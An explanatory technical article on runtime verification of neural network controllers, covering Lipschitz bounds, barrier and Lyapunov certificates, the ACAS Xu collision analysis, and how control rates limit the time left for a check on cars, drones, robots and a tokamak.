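# Runtime verification of neural network controllers and fast Lipschitz certificates

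## Neural network controllers, certificates and runtime checks

A neural network controller is a program that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for that system, using a function fitted to data rather than written by hand. These controllers can steer a car, fly a drone or help hold a plasma in place. Runtime verification means checking a stated property of such a system while it runs. A Lipschitz certificate is a proven limit on how much the network's output can change for a given change in its input, and is one thing a runtime check could compute between commands.

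### A car that keeps its lane

When a small car has to stay in its lane, the car on its road is the plant, the physical system under control. Its state is the set of numbers that determines what it will do next under a given command, here its distance from the centre line, its heading and its speed. The controller receives a measurement, such as a camera image, rather than the state itself, and returns a command, such as a steering angle. The command moves the car, which changes the next image and therefore the next command, so the plant and controller form a closed loop. The time between two successive commands is the control period.

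Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues (2017), in *DeepPicar*, built such a car from a toy chassis, a webcam and a 35-dollar computer. Its program reads a frame, shrinks it to 200 by 66 pixels, runs the network, sets the steering motor and waits for the next period. At 30 commands a second, each period lasts 33.3 milliseconds. The program's work took 22.86 milliseconds on average, about four fifths of it in the network, and any check has to fit into the time that remains. A slower sensor allows a longer period. In *DeepPicarMicro* (2022), where a tiny microcontroller drives the same model of toy car, the camera delivers 7.5 images a second, so each pass through the loop has 133 milliseconds.

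The lane-keeping problem is small enough to write down. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, study an aircraft that taxis at v = 5 metres per second with a camera on its wing. Its state is the sideways distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. With d for the distance between front and back wheels (also 5 metres) and φ for the steering angle, the motion is

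p′ = v sin θ,  θ′ = (v/d) tan φ

where the dash means rate of change. A network estimates p and θ from the image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a command: φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. The minus signs steer the aircraft back towards the line.

The steering angle does not appear in the first equation because steering affects the aircraft's position only by changing its heading. A late or wrong command therefore affects the position a little while later. At one command a second, the rate that earlier work on this aircraft assumed, the aircraft rolls 5 metres between commands, while at 30 a second it would roll about 17 centimetres.

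### What the network computes, and why engineers want one

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. The most common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In symbols, with x⁰ the measurement,

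xᵏ⁺¹ = ReLU(Wᵏxᵏ + bᵏ),

and the last layer, which has no ReLU, produces the command. As long as the same entries stay positive, the whole computation collapses to one linear function. A ReLU network is therefore a patchwork of flat pieces, each with its own slope.

A toy case makes this concrete. Let the only input be the car's offset p, between −1 and 1 metre, and let the network have three ReLU units:

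f(p) = −0.5·max(0, p) + 0.5·max(0, −p) − 10·max(0, p − 0.95).

For every offset p up to 0.95, the output is −0.5p, a gentle correction. Past 0.95, the third unit switches on and the slope jumps to −10.5. With three units, anyone can find the steep piece by reading the formula, but the DeepPicar network has about 250,000 weights and biases, too many to check that way.

Training sets the network's weights. Bechtel and colleagues drove their car by hand, recorded video and steering, and trained the network to imitate the driver. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error to improve a score. A network can also be trained to imitate a controller that works but runs too slowly, such as model predictive control. This method chooses each command by solving a new optimisation problem over a short future period, subject to a model of the plant and to limits such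 as the lane's edges. A network trained on the optimiser's answers gives nearly the same commands with a small fraction of the computation.

Replacing a well-designed optimiser with a neural network that copies it gives up a guarantee. The optimiser enforces the limits explicitly, which the network generally cannot do, as *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) points out. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) adds that small approximation errors alone do not in general guarantee stability or respect for the limits. For example, if the optimiser commands exactly the steering needed to keep a car's wheel on the lane line, a network that commands slightly less will let the wheel cross it.

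There are ways to recover some of the guarantee. In the simulations of *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025), the plain network was the fastest controller but had no guarantees. A network built to satisfy the safety and stability conditions took about ten times as long. Solving the optimisation afresh was also significantly slower than the plain network, but it was safe and stable up to numerical error. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) instead treat the network's error as a bounded disturbance and design the original optimiser to withstand any disturbance within that bound. A network whose error stays within the bound therefore keeps the optimiser's safety and stability.

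### Stability, safety and certificates

Stability means, roughly, that the car returns to the centre line after a gust and stays near it. Safety means that it never enters a forbidden state, such as the verge. Neither implies the other. A car that weaves from side to side forever without touching the verge is safe, but it isn't stable because it never settles. If the car instead swings onto the verge and then settles back at the centre, it is stable but has entered a forbidden state.

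A certificate is a computed result that proves such a property under stated assumptions. In control theory it is often a function that assigns a number to every state. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) lists three common types: Lyapunov functions, which establish stability; barrier functions, which establish safety; and contraction metrics, which concern whether neighbouring trajectories converge. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give the usual conditions for a barrier function B. It must be non-negative at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one. Wherever B is non-negative, its rate of change as the system moves must be at least −α(B), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B can therefore decrease while it is positive but not when it is 0, so the state never enters the unsafe set.

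Finding a B that works takes some thought even for a lane. Suppose the lane's edges lie at p = ±1 and B = 1 − p². The rate of change of B is −2pv sin θ, which is negative at the right-hand edge whenever the vehicle points outward. No steering angle φ changes this, because φ does not appear in the expression. A usable B must also take the heading into account and treat a vehicle that is still inside the lane but pointing sharply out of it as already unsafe. Researchers now often train a second network to serve as B, but that network may be wrong, so the certificate has to be checked too.

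A check is sound if it never certifies something false. A sound check may still reject a car that would have been fine, and a check that rejected every car would be sound but useless. The design problem is to keep the check sound while rejecting as few cars as possible.

### Testing, proving and checking during operation

In a test by Bechtel and colleagues, the DeepPicar car stayed on one of its tracks at half throttle for over ten minutes before they stopped the run. At 30 commands a second, ten minutes is 18,000 commands without a failure. This is good evidence about that car on that track but weak evidence about other conditions, because the network's accuracy varied with factors such as lighting. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, which provides empirical evidence and finds failures, from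 formal verification, which provides guarantees.

A proof before deployment covers every state in a stated region, including those that no test visited. Open-loop verification proves that the network's output avoids a set of unsafe values for every input in a given set. Closed-loop verification proves a property of the network and plant running together, such as that a taxiing aircraft never leaves the runway. An open-loop result about steering angles does not by itself establish where the aircraft will go. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues describe closed-loop verification as often the harder of the two.

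Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, describe runtime verification as the analysis of a single execution trace, which sacrifices coverage for precise information about the running system. Falcone and Sánchez consider it more rigorous than testing and more practical than exhaustive verification. Bartocci and colleagues acknowledge that the terminology is unsettled, and some writers reserve "monitoring" for checks that also intervene. For controllers, it is useful to define runtime verification broadly, as checking a stated property during operation on the current state, the network's current weights, or both. Checking the weights matters when the network keeps learning while the plant runs.

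Henzinger and colleagues use a simple count to show how much less work it takes to check a certificate along the system's path than over the whole state space. If a check needs 100 grid points along each axis, a state space with four variables needs 100 million points, while a single path through it needs about 100. The path isn't known in advance, so their monitor computes a region that is certain to contain the next stretch of it and verifies the certificate on that region. If verification succeeds, the certificate's condition holds for the whole stretch. A failure may come from a state in the region that the system would never have reached.

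A monitor's negative verdict is useful only if something trustworthy can then take over. In the Simplex architecture, on which Zheng and colleagues build their runtime layer, a learned controller drives until the monitor detects a violation, and then a verified safe controller overrides it. The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues issues a warning, which can trigger any fail-safe response the engineer has provided. For the lane-keeping car, the fallback might only brake in a straight line. It needs time to act, so the warning must come early. If the monitor receives a state reading every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds, Henzinger and colleagues require the monitor to look 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish its computation in less than ε seconds. For a car that reads its state 30 times a second and needs one second to stop, the monitor must therefore verify the next 1.07 seconds of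 motion in under 33 milliseconds.

### How far the command can move

The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply a function can respond. A function f is Lipschitz on a set of inputs if there is a number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for all x and y in the set, where the double bars mean the length of a vector. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. If L = 2 and a sensor error shifts the measurement by 0.05, the command moves by at most 0.1. For the taxiing aircraft's steering rule, which is linear, L is the length of the vector of its two coefficients, √(0.74² + 0.44²), or about 0.86. (That figure adds a distance to an angle, so it changes if someone measures the offset in feet. Lipschitz constants always depend on the units and the norm.)

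The constant is global if the set contains every possible input, and local if it covers only a region. In the toy network, the global constant is 10.5 because of the steep piece past 0.95, while the local constant for offsets between −0.9 and 0.9 is 0.5. Near the centre, a measurement error of 0.05 moves the command by 0.025, but at the edge the same error can move it by 0.525. The local constant describes the car's present situation far better, but it holds only while the inputs stay inside the region, and somebody has to check that they do.

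Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, and under a standard assumption of complexity theory even a good approximation is infeasible (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). For large networks, engineers therefore use a Lipschitz bound, a proven upper limit on the constant. The bound that takes the least computation multiplies together one number per layer, but *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that a global bound of this sort can be arbitrarily loose compared with the local constant around a given input. Methods that give tighter bounds require more computation.

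An upper bound on a Lipschitz constant is still sound if it is too high. Luo and colleagues found that earlier work gave 1 as the constant of the sigmoid, a smooth alternative to ReLU, when the exact value is 1/4, so bounds that use 1 are looser than necessary. Bounds that are too low are dangerous, and some methods that can produce them have been published. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a family of bounds in which the tighter ones take more computation. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) cites later counterexamples to the version with a full matrix of adjustable terms, and uses the diagonal version, which avoids them.

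The largest slope measured at a sample of inputs is only a lower bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, so it cannot serve as a certificate, which needs an upper bound. In the toy network, the steep piece fills one fortieth of the input range, and twenty random samples miss it about 60 per cent of the time. The estimate is then 0.5, while the true constant is 10.5. Sampling is even less reliable when the network has more input dimensions. For example, a steep patch that spans a tenth of the range in each of six dimensions fills a millionth of the volume.

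The same thing happens with real networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) compared random sampling with an active search for bad inputs on recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. Sampling always gave the smaller figure, and the gap grew with the length of the input sequence. CLEVER refines sampling by fitting a distribution to the sampled slopes and extrapolating to the largest. Luo and colleagues describe it as scalable and often tight, but without a formal certificate. Lower bounds are still useful for judging how tight a proven upper bound is. For single-step sequences, the certified bound for the recurrent networks was less than 1 per cent above the best lower bound, so it could hardly be tightened further.

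Whether a proven bound helps a moving car depends on three questions. The first is when a controller that was proved safe in advance still needs a check during operation. The second is how fast that check must run, since sensing and the network itself use up most of the control period. The third is how much a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant adds to what is known about the closed loop. A network that outputs the same steering angle for every image has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but it would steer the car off the road at the first bend.

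## Proofs made before deployment and when they stop applying

If an engineer proves before the first run that a controller will keep its vehicle on the road, whether the controller still needs checking at every command depends on what the proof assumes. Such proofs usually assume a frozen network, one whose weights stay the same while the plant runs. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) state this assumption explicitly for the aircraft controller they analyse in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*.

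### Covering the states with cells

A common offline method divides the plant's states into small cells and works out where each one can lead. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues describe it for their taxiing aircraft. A verification tool first finds the range of commands the network can give anywhere in a cell. The plant's equations turn that range into a set containing every state the aircraft could be in one step later, and the verifier records which cells this set touches. Repeating this for every cell produces a map with arrows from each cell to all its possible successors. The verifier can then follow the arrows from the cells where the aircraft may begin until it finds no new cells. If none of the cells it reaches is unsafe, the aircraft stays on the runway however long it taxis. The search also works backwards, from the unsafe cells to every cell that could lead to one.

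For example, suppose the aircraft is in the cell between 0 and 0.2 metres to the right of the centre line and between 0 and 0.05 radians outward. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the network estimates the state perfectly and gives ten commands a second. The steering rule φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ then produces commands between −0.17 and 0. A tenth of a second later, the heading is between −0.017 and 0.05 radians and the offset is between −0.009 and 0.225 metres. If all cells are the same size, this set of states overlaps six of them.

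Two of those six cells lie to the left of the centre line, and no aircraft in the original cell can get there in a tenth of a second. They appear because the calculation pairs an offset of 0 with the strongest steering command, which the rule gives only near an offset of 0.2. False arrows like these leave the proof sound, since they only add states to the set, but they accumulate with each step. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that more frequent commands usually improve control but shrink the area that this kind of analysis can prove safe, because every extra step adds error.

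Their own method avoids the problem by treating the command as changing continuously. In each region it replaces the network with a linear formula plus a bound on the formula's error. It then checks that, during a step, the aircraft can't leave the region where the formula holds.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Dividing each axis into ten gives 100 cells for the aircraft's two state variables and a million for a plant with six, and every cell needs its own query to the verification tool. Earlier researchers shrank the aircraft's camera images to 8 by 16 grey pixels, but dividing each pixel's range into ten would still give 10¹²⁸ cells. They therefore replaced the camera with a second network that generates an image from the offset, the heading and two further numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. This reduces the input to four dimensions, but the proof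 covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a wet runway at dusk.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Networks can pass many checks in isolation and still fail once they control a system. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it gives one of five instructions: do nothing, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. The original design looks up the instruction in more than 2 gigabytes of tables, which Clavière and colleagues describe as too large for older avionics. Its designers proposed 45 small networks that approximate the tables in about 3 megabytes. The previous instruction and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network runs.

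These networks became a popular test for verification tools, mostly for open-loop properties. One such property is that the network commands a turn if the intruder (the other aircraft) is straight ahead and approaching. Even if a network satisfies this property, the aircraft can still collide, because the turn may come too late or a later command may undo it.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether the aircraft actually avoid each other. Their model is a generous one:

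- The intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed between 0 and 1,200 feet per second.
- The aircraft with ACAS Xu also keeps a constant speed, between 100 and 1,200 feet per second, and follows every instruction exactly and at once.
- The sensors make no errors.
- Every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart (about 18.5 kilometres), beyond the system's operating range.
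- A collision means a horizontal distance under 500 feet with no vertical separation, and the model looks for one once a second.

They also rounded the state to a grid before each run of a network, so the network receives only a finite number of inputs and the verifier can run it on each one, whatever the network's size or layer types. They divided all the unsafe states into 1,267,200 pieces and worked backward from the collisions. For each piece, their program computed where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and kept the states in which the network would have given the instruction that led to the collision. It repeated this step until no states remained or it reached a valid starting state for an encounter.

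The program usually found a collision in under a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get clear. In a more worrying case, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into that path.

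The model leaves out sensor noise and pilot delay, so neither can explain these collisions. The collisions are therefore strong evidence against the networks, though only against the early prototype named in the paper's title. Random testing would have missed many of them. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million and saw about 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft were at equal altitude. The average fell to 0.07 per batch when the vertical separation changed during the encounter. The aircraft with ACAS Xu never flew faster than 452 feet per second in the equal-altitude collisions, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882.

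The search also proved that the rounded system has no collisions when the aircraft with ACAS Xu flies at 1,000 feet per second or more. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases on a server with 128 virtual processors. It is weaker evidence than the collisions, because here the generous assumptions favour the system. It does not establish anything definite about the original networks without rounding. Since the model checks for collisions only once a second, two aircraft closing at up to 2,400 feet per second could also cross a danger zone 1,000 feet wide between checks. Bak and Tran mention that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. Clavière and colleagues cover every instant, but for a much narrower set of encounters, in which the two aircraft fly at equal altitude and start at 700 and 600 feet per second.

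One of the collisions shows a limit of Lipschitz bounds. A few seconds before it happens, the instruction flips from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder wraps around from −π to π. Both values describe the same direction, but as inputs to the network they are 2π apart. A network with Lipschitz constant L may change its output by up to 2πL across that gap. A small L would limit the jump but not remove its cause, which is how the system encodes the angle.

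### The case for proving everything in advance

Engineers trained the ACAS Xu networks first, and others looked for guarantees afterwards. Designers can do much better by building the guarantee in, which is the best argument against runtime checks.

The simplest property to build into a network is the Lipschitz bound. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If every weight matrix in a ReLU network has a spectral norm of at most 1, the network can't magnify a change in its input, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Multiplying the output by L then gives a network with bound L.

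*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to enforce, during training, a rule on the weight matrices that guarantees a Lipschitz bound. Adding a penalty for breaking the rule only brings the weights close to satisfying it, so the bound doesn't strictly hold. To make it hold exactly, designers can train unrestricted parameters and pass them through a formula that always returns an admissible matrix, or they can start with matrices that preserve the length of every vector and use training steps that maintain this property. After training, the program can usually store the finished matrices, so the network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

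This approach assumes a known way to constrain every layer. Attention layers, the main component of language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs unless designers alter them. The bound also describes only the network. Brau and colleagues note that a certificate shows only that a classifier's answer is stable, so a classifier that gives a wrong answer with high confidence will give the same wrong answer for all nearby inputs.

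Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, include the plant in the proof. They train two Lipschitz networks together, a controller and a Lyapunov function V. V works like a distance from the target state, and if it decreases along every path, the plant approaches the target. The Lipschitz bound speeds up the verification. To show that a quantity Φ is non-negative everywhere in a box, the program computes Φ at the midpoint and subtracts K times the distance from there to a corner, where K is a Lipschitz bound for Φ. If the result is non-negative, the whole box passes. If not, the program cuts the box in two and checks each half. Bounds on higher derivatives let larger boxes pass.

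Using one graphics card and a two-layer V, Wei and colleagues report these average times:

| System | State variables | Time to show that V is positive | Time to show that V decreases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.31 s | 0.71 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 0.31 s | 1.92 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 0.34 s | 1.29 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 0.35 s | 13.3 s |
| Drone moving in a plane | 6 | 0.79 s | 506 s |
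| Robot arm | 8 | 9.05 s | 9.5 h |

An earlier solver that many researchers use for this task, dReal, had not finished the drone's decrease condition after six hours. Nine and a half hours is nothing much for a robot arm that will work for years, provided the proof has to be done only once. (The procedure also stops with a success when its upper and lower estimates of Φ's minimum agree to within a set tolerance. In those cases Φ might be negative by up to that tolerance.)

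The proof requires a known model of the plant, a known limit on disturbances and a controller that receives the full state. It also holds only in a certain region, which for the pendulum covers 72 per cent of the states that Wei and colleagues considered, compared with 23 per cent for a standard linear design. V need not decrease very close to the upright position, so the proof shows that the pendulum gets near upright and stays there, but not that it settles exactly upright.

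For networks that imitate model predictive control, Alsmeier and colleagues have to prove that the copying error never exceeds ε, the limit for which they designed the optimiser. Here the Lipschitz constants do the work. At a state x near a training point x*,

error at x ≤ error at x* + (L_MPC + L_NN)‖x − x*‖,

where L_MPC and L_NN are Lipschitz bounds for the optimiser's commands and the network's. If the error at every training point is at most ε_D, it is enough to have a training point within

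δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN)

of every state. They tested this on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables. With ε = 0.05, ε_D = 0.01 and bounds of 3.15 and 3.5, the distance δ is about 0.006, and covering the region took 6.4 million training points. The number of points grows like (R/δ)ⁿ for a region of width R in n dimensions. In return, the network needed 0.59 milliseconds per command on average, while the optimiser needed 20.73. Its largest error in 16,000 evaluations was 0.0009.

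The theorem is rigorous, but its application to the reactor depends on several quantities that nobody has proved. The least certain is the optimiser's Lipschitz constant, L_MPC, which Alsmeier and colleagues estimated from slopes at 10,000 points and which may therefore be too low. The trained network's worst error on its training points was 0.0014, below the permitted 0.01, so the formula still guarantees the error limit of 0.05 if the true constant is below about 4.6, which is 45 per cent above the estimate. A larger constant would invalidate the proof. The theorem also requires each state to have a training point within the same smooth piece of the optimiser's control law, which dense sampling alone doesn't ensure. Alsmeier and colleagues also estimated the set of safe starting states on a grid.

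If the network is frozen, the plant model is trustworthy and the state is inside the verified region, there is little reason to recompute a Lipschitz bound for the whole network during operation. The bound will be the same because the weights haven't changed.

### What ends an offline guarantee

If a network keeps learning during operation, its first update makes it a different network from the one in the proof. A new Lipschitz bound is most useful in this case, because it can show that the old proof still covers the updated network's commands. Suppose the offline proof allowed any command within 0.1 of the original network's command at the centre of a certain cell, the cell's corners are 0.1 from the centre, and the updated network has a certified Lipschitz bound of 0.86. The updated network's commands in the cell then differ from its command at the centre by at most 0.086. If the update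 moved the centre's command by no more than 0.014, the proof already covers every command the new network can give in that cell. The old map of cells still holds, and nobody has to repeat the plant calculations.

Restoring the guarantee this way takes one new bound and one run of the network per cell. That is very little work for a two-dimensional plant with 100 cells but a lot for a six-dimensional plant with a million, though a runtime check could cover only the cells the vehicle is about to enter. If the update moved a cell's command too far, the engineer has to recompute the arrows from that cell and check whether any of them leads somewhere unsafe.

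When the plant drifts from its model, a new bound on the network repairs nothing. If the aircraft taxis at 8 metres per second and the proof assumed 5, it covers 60 per cent more ground between commands, and some arrows may be missing from the map. The network's Lipschitz constant is exactly what it was before. Wei and colleagues say plainly that their method can't certify an unknown plant. It can tolerate a model error of known size, and in that calculation the network's bound does play a part. If the model is exact at the target state, its error at state x is at most

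(K_x + K_u γ)‖x‖,

where γ is the controller's Lipschitz bound, and K_x and K_u limit how fast the model error grows with the state and with the command. A smaller γ makes the second term smaller. But K_x and K_u describe the plant, so they have to come from measurements of the plant, and the guarantee is only as good as those measurements. A statistical estimate that holds with 95 per cent confidence gives a proof that holds with 95 per cent confidence.

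A plant can also match its model exactly and still leave the region that the proof covers. In ACAS Xu, a small departure is enough to reach an unsafe case. The restricted proof begins at 1,000 feet per second, and Bak and Tran found a collision at 964. A global Lipschitz bound on the network still holds outside the proved region, but it isn't enough on its own to predict where the aircraft will go, so someone would have to verify the new region with the plant included.

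Detecting that the state is about to leave the verified region is much easier. With a Lyapunov function V, that region consists of the states where V is below some threshold, so the check only has to evaluate V once and compare it with the threshold. A Lipschitz bound on V helps a little here, because multiplying it by the largest sensor error gives the margin by which the computed V must stay below the threshold. Designers can calculate this margin in advance. Even a frozen network needs this check at runtime, but the check requires no new certificate for the network.

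Finally, someone may change the specification, for instance by narrowing the lane or requiring a wider gap between aircraft. A new Lipschitz bound would prove that the controller meets the new specification only if the new requirement were a limit on how sharply the command may respond. The work needed depends on the type of proof. In a map of cells, the arrows depend on the network and the plant, so the verifier can mark different cells as unsafe and repeat the search along the old arrows. In the scheme of Alsmeier and colleagues, the limits are part of the optimiser, so changing them requires a new optimiser, new training data and a new network.

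### Projecting the weights after each update

There is an obvious objection to computing fresh bounds for a network that learns in operation. If training can enforce a Lipschitz bound at every step, so can learning in operation, and then nobody needs a new certificate. Alsmeier and colleagues use a simple version of this in their offline training. After each step, they multiply the spectral norms of the layers together, along with the Lipschitz constants of the activations. If the product L̂ exceeds the chosen limit L, they multiply each of the m weight matrices by

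(L / L̂)^(1/m),

which brings the product back to exactly L. The reactor network has four weight matrices and a limit of 3.5. If an update raised the product to 7, each matrix would shrink by a factor of about 0.84.

The objection is right about the bound. Projection maintains the Lipschitz bound after every update, provided the program doesn't underestimate the norms. The usual iterative method approaches a spectral norm from below, so a strict version of the projection needs a margin. For small networks, the calculation takes little compute. A controller whose safety depended only on its Lipschitz bound would need no further certificate for its weights.

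Few controllers are like that. Adding a constant b to the taxiing aircraft's steering rule gives φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ + b. The Lipschitz constant is 0.86 whatever b is, because b cancels when one output is subtracted from another. But the aircraft now settles where the steering angle is zero, at p = b/0.74, so an update that sets b to 0.74 leaves it a metre to the side of the centre line. Flipping the signs of the two coefficients is worse, because the aircraft then steers away from the line. Projection would leave both updates unchanged, since the Lipschitz constant is still 0.86.

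The reactor scheme has the same gap. Its proof depends on the network's Lipschitz bound and its accuracy at the training points, but projection preserves only the bound. Projection can reduce the accuracy, because shrinking the weights changes the commands. Restoring the proof after an update would require testing the network again at all 6.4 million points, which would take about an hour at 0.59 milliseconds each, one after another. Testing many points at once would be faster, but probably not fast enough to finish in the few milliseconds between commands on a fast vehicle. If the controller changes, the Lyapunov proofs require verifying the decrease condition again, and that verification took hours for the robot arm.

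Projection can also reduce performance unnecessarily, because the product of the norms can be much larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies its first entry by 4 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. No input change grows more than fourfold, but the product of the norms is 16. If the limit is 4, projection halves both matrices and cuts the network's response to a quarter, although the network already met the limit. A tighter certificate would have shown that the weights could stay as they were. A fast Lipschitz calculation is therefore useful in a network that learns, as long as another check covers the effects of its commands.

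Any runtime check must finish before the command is due. In the model that Clavière and colleagues use, the controller may take some time to compute, but always less than one control period. A check that delayed the command beyond that limit would break an assumption of the proof it was meant to extend.

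## Control rates and the time left for a check

The time available for a check depends first on how often the network issues a command, which is often less frequent than the adjustments of the motors. In *LoComposition* (2026), a network on the robot dog Go2 gives every joint a new target angle 50 times a second, while a separate loop sends the latest targets to the robot 500 times a second. A simple rule then turns each target into a torque:

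torque = K_p × (target − angle) − K_d × joint speed

The humanoid in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) has the same two rates. A check on either network has up to 20 milliseconds, rather than the 2 milliseconds of the inner loop. If a command is late, the joints keep moving towards their previous targets.

The inner loop also affects what a Lipschitz bound on the network means for the robot. *HWC-Loco* (2025) sets K_p at the hips of a 47-kilogram humanoid to 200 newton-metres per radian, so a jump of 0.1 radians in the network's target for a hip makes the torque jump by 20 newton-metres.

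### Measured rates

Other robots divide the work differently. In *Mind the Phase* (2026), the robot dog Spot receives its joint targets over a cable from a desktop computer and controls the joints on board. In *AcroRL* (2026), a network that flips a drone upside down runs on top of two faster loops, one for position and one for orientation. In *MonoRace* (2026), Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues removed the inner loops, so a network with three layers of 64 neurons commands the motors directly. Their drone beat three human world champions in a knockout race. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues did the same with a smaller network inside PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot.

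Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) used a one-tenth-scale racing car, the F1/10, in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. The fastest physical system here is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields confine a hot plasma. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) used one network to command all 19 control coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne.

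| Plant | Source | Network commands per second | Control period | Faster inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model racing car | Musau and colleagues | 20 | 50 ms | None reported |
| Robot dog Go2 | *LoComposition* | 50 | 20 ms | 500 Hz |
| Drone that flips over | *AcroRL* | 50 | 20 ms | 100 Hz and 1 kHz |
| Robot dog Spot | *Mind the Phase* | About 55 | 18 ms | On board, rate not given |
| Racing drone | Bahnam and colleagues | 500 | 2 ms | None |
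| Drone with the PX4 autopilot | Hegre and colleagues | 650 | 1.5 ms | None |
| TCV tokamak | Degrave and colleagues | 10,000 | 0.1 ms | None |

The tokamak needs its high control rate because a tall, narrow plasma is unstable. Degrave and colleagues stabilised one whose vertical displacement had a growth rate above 1,400 per second. Without correction, such a displacement grows by about 15 per cent in one control period and fourfold in a millisecond. TCV still works at this speed. In *Experimental validation of a fast control-oriented, physics-informed surrogate model*, Grandin, Mele and colleagues (2026) present a network they built for 10 kHz shape control there. The network only estimates the state of the plasma, which alone takes up to 100 microseconds.

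Power converters may be faster still. *On Physics-Informed Neural Network Control for Power Electronics* (2024) simulates one that switches 20,000 times a second, or once every 50 microseconds. A simulation can pause while the network runs, so this rate doesn't show that real hardware could keep up. *Flatness-based Neural Network Control of DC-DC Converters* (2026) links jitter in the duty cycle, the fraction of time the switch is on, to the network's inference rate.

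### The computation budget

If the steps run one after another, the time left for a check is

budget = control period − sensing and state estimation − inference − actuation − reserve for the fallback.

In an example with invented figures, a controller runs at 100 Hz, so its period is 10 milliseconds. Sensing and state estimation take 2 milliseconds, inference takes 0.5, actuation takes 1, and the fallback needs a reserve of 1.5, which leaves 5 milliseconds for the check. The whole period is only 1 millisecond at 1 kHz and 0.1 milliseconds at 10 kHz.

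Slowing the controller down leaves more time for a check. With the same overheads, halving the rate from 100 to 50 Hz triples the time left, from 5 milliseconds to 15. Some plants tolerate the slower rate. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, balanced a pole on a physical cart and flew a drone at both 50 and 100 Hz. But slowing down can reduce performance. Paluch, Bolli and colleagues (2024), in *FPGA Hardware Neural Control of CartPole and F1TENTH Race Car*, trained networks to imitate an optimiser and ran them on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer configures for one task. The networks matched the optimiser in simulation but outperformed it on physical hardware because they could issue commands faster.

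Published inference times make the time left for a check look longer than it is, because they leave out other delays. The networks of Cao and colleagues take between 10 and 259 microseconds on a small microcontroller and leave it idle for over 97 per cent of each period, but that figure counts only the network. *Around the World* (2026) reports that the network of a 270-gram walking robot uses about 3 per cent of a 20-millisecond period, excluding sensor and data-bus delays. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026), the median inference time is 1.06 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. However, the drone's video arrives by radio with a variable delay, and the system dropped 30.51 per cent of the frames it received, problems that a faster network would not fix.

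Hegre and colleagues report that inference takes 93.4 microseconds and the whole neural control loop, including preparation of the inputs and outputs, takes 137.6 microseconds. This leaves about 1.4 milliseconds of the control period, but the autopilot's other tasks and the fallback need some of that time. Memory is also tight because the network has to fit into 50 kilobytes. Some certificates use a matrix with a row and a column for every hidden neuron. For this network's 96 hidden neurons, one such matrix would take 74 kilobytes if stored in full in double precision.

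The tokamak leaves far less time for a check. Signal processing and logging use half of its 100-microsecond cycle. Degrave and colleagues chose a network architecture that could run in the other 50 microseconds, and a check would have to share that time with the network.

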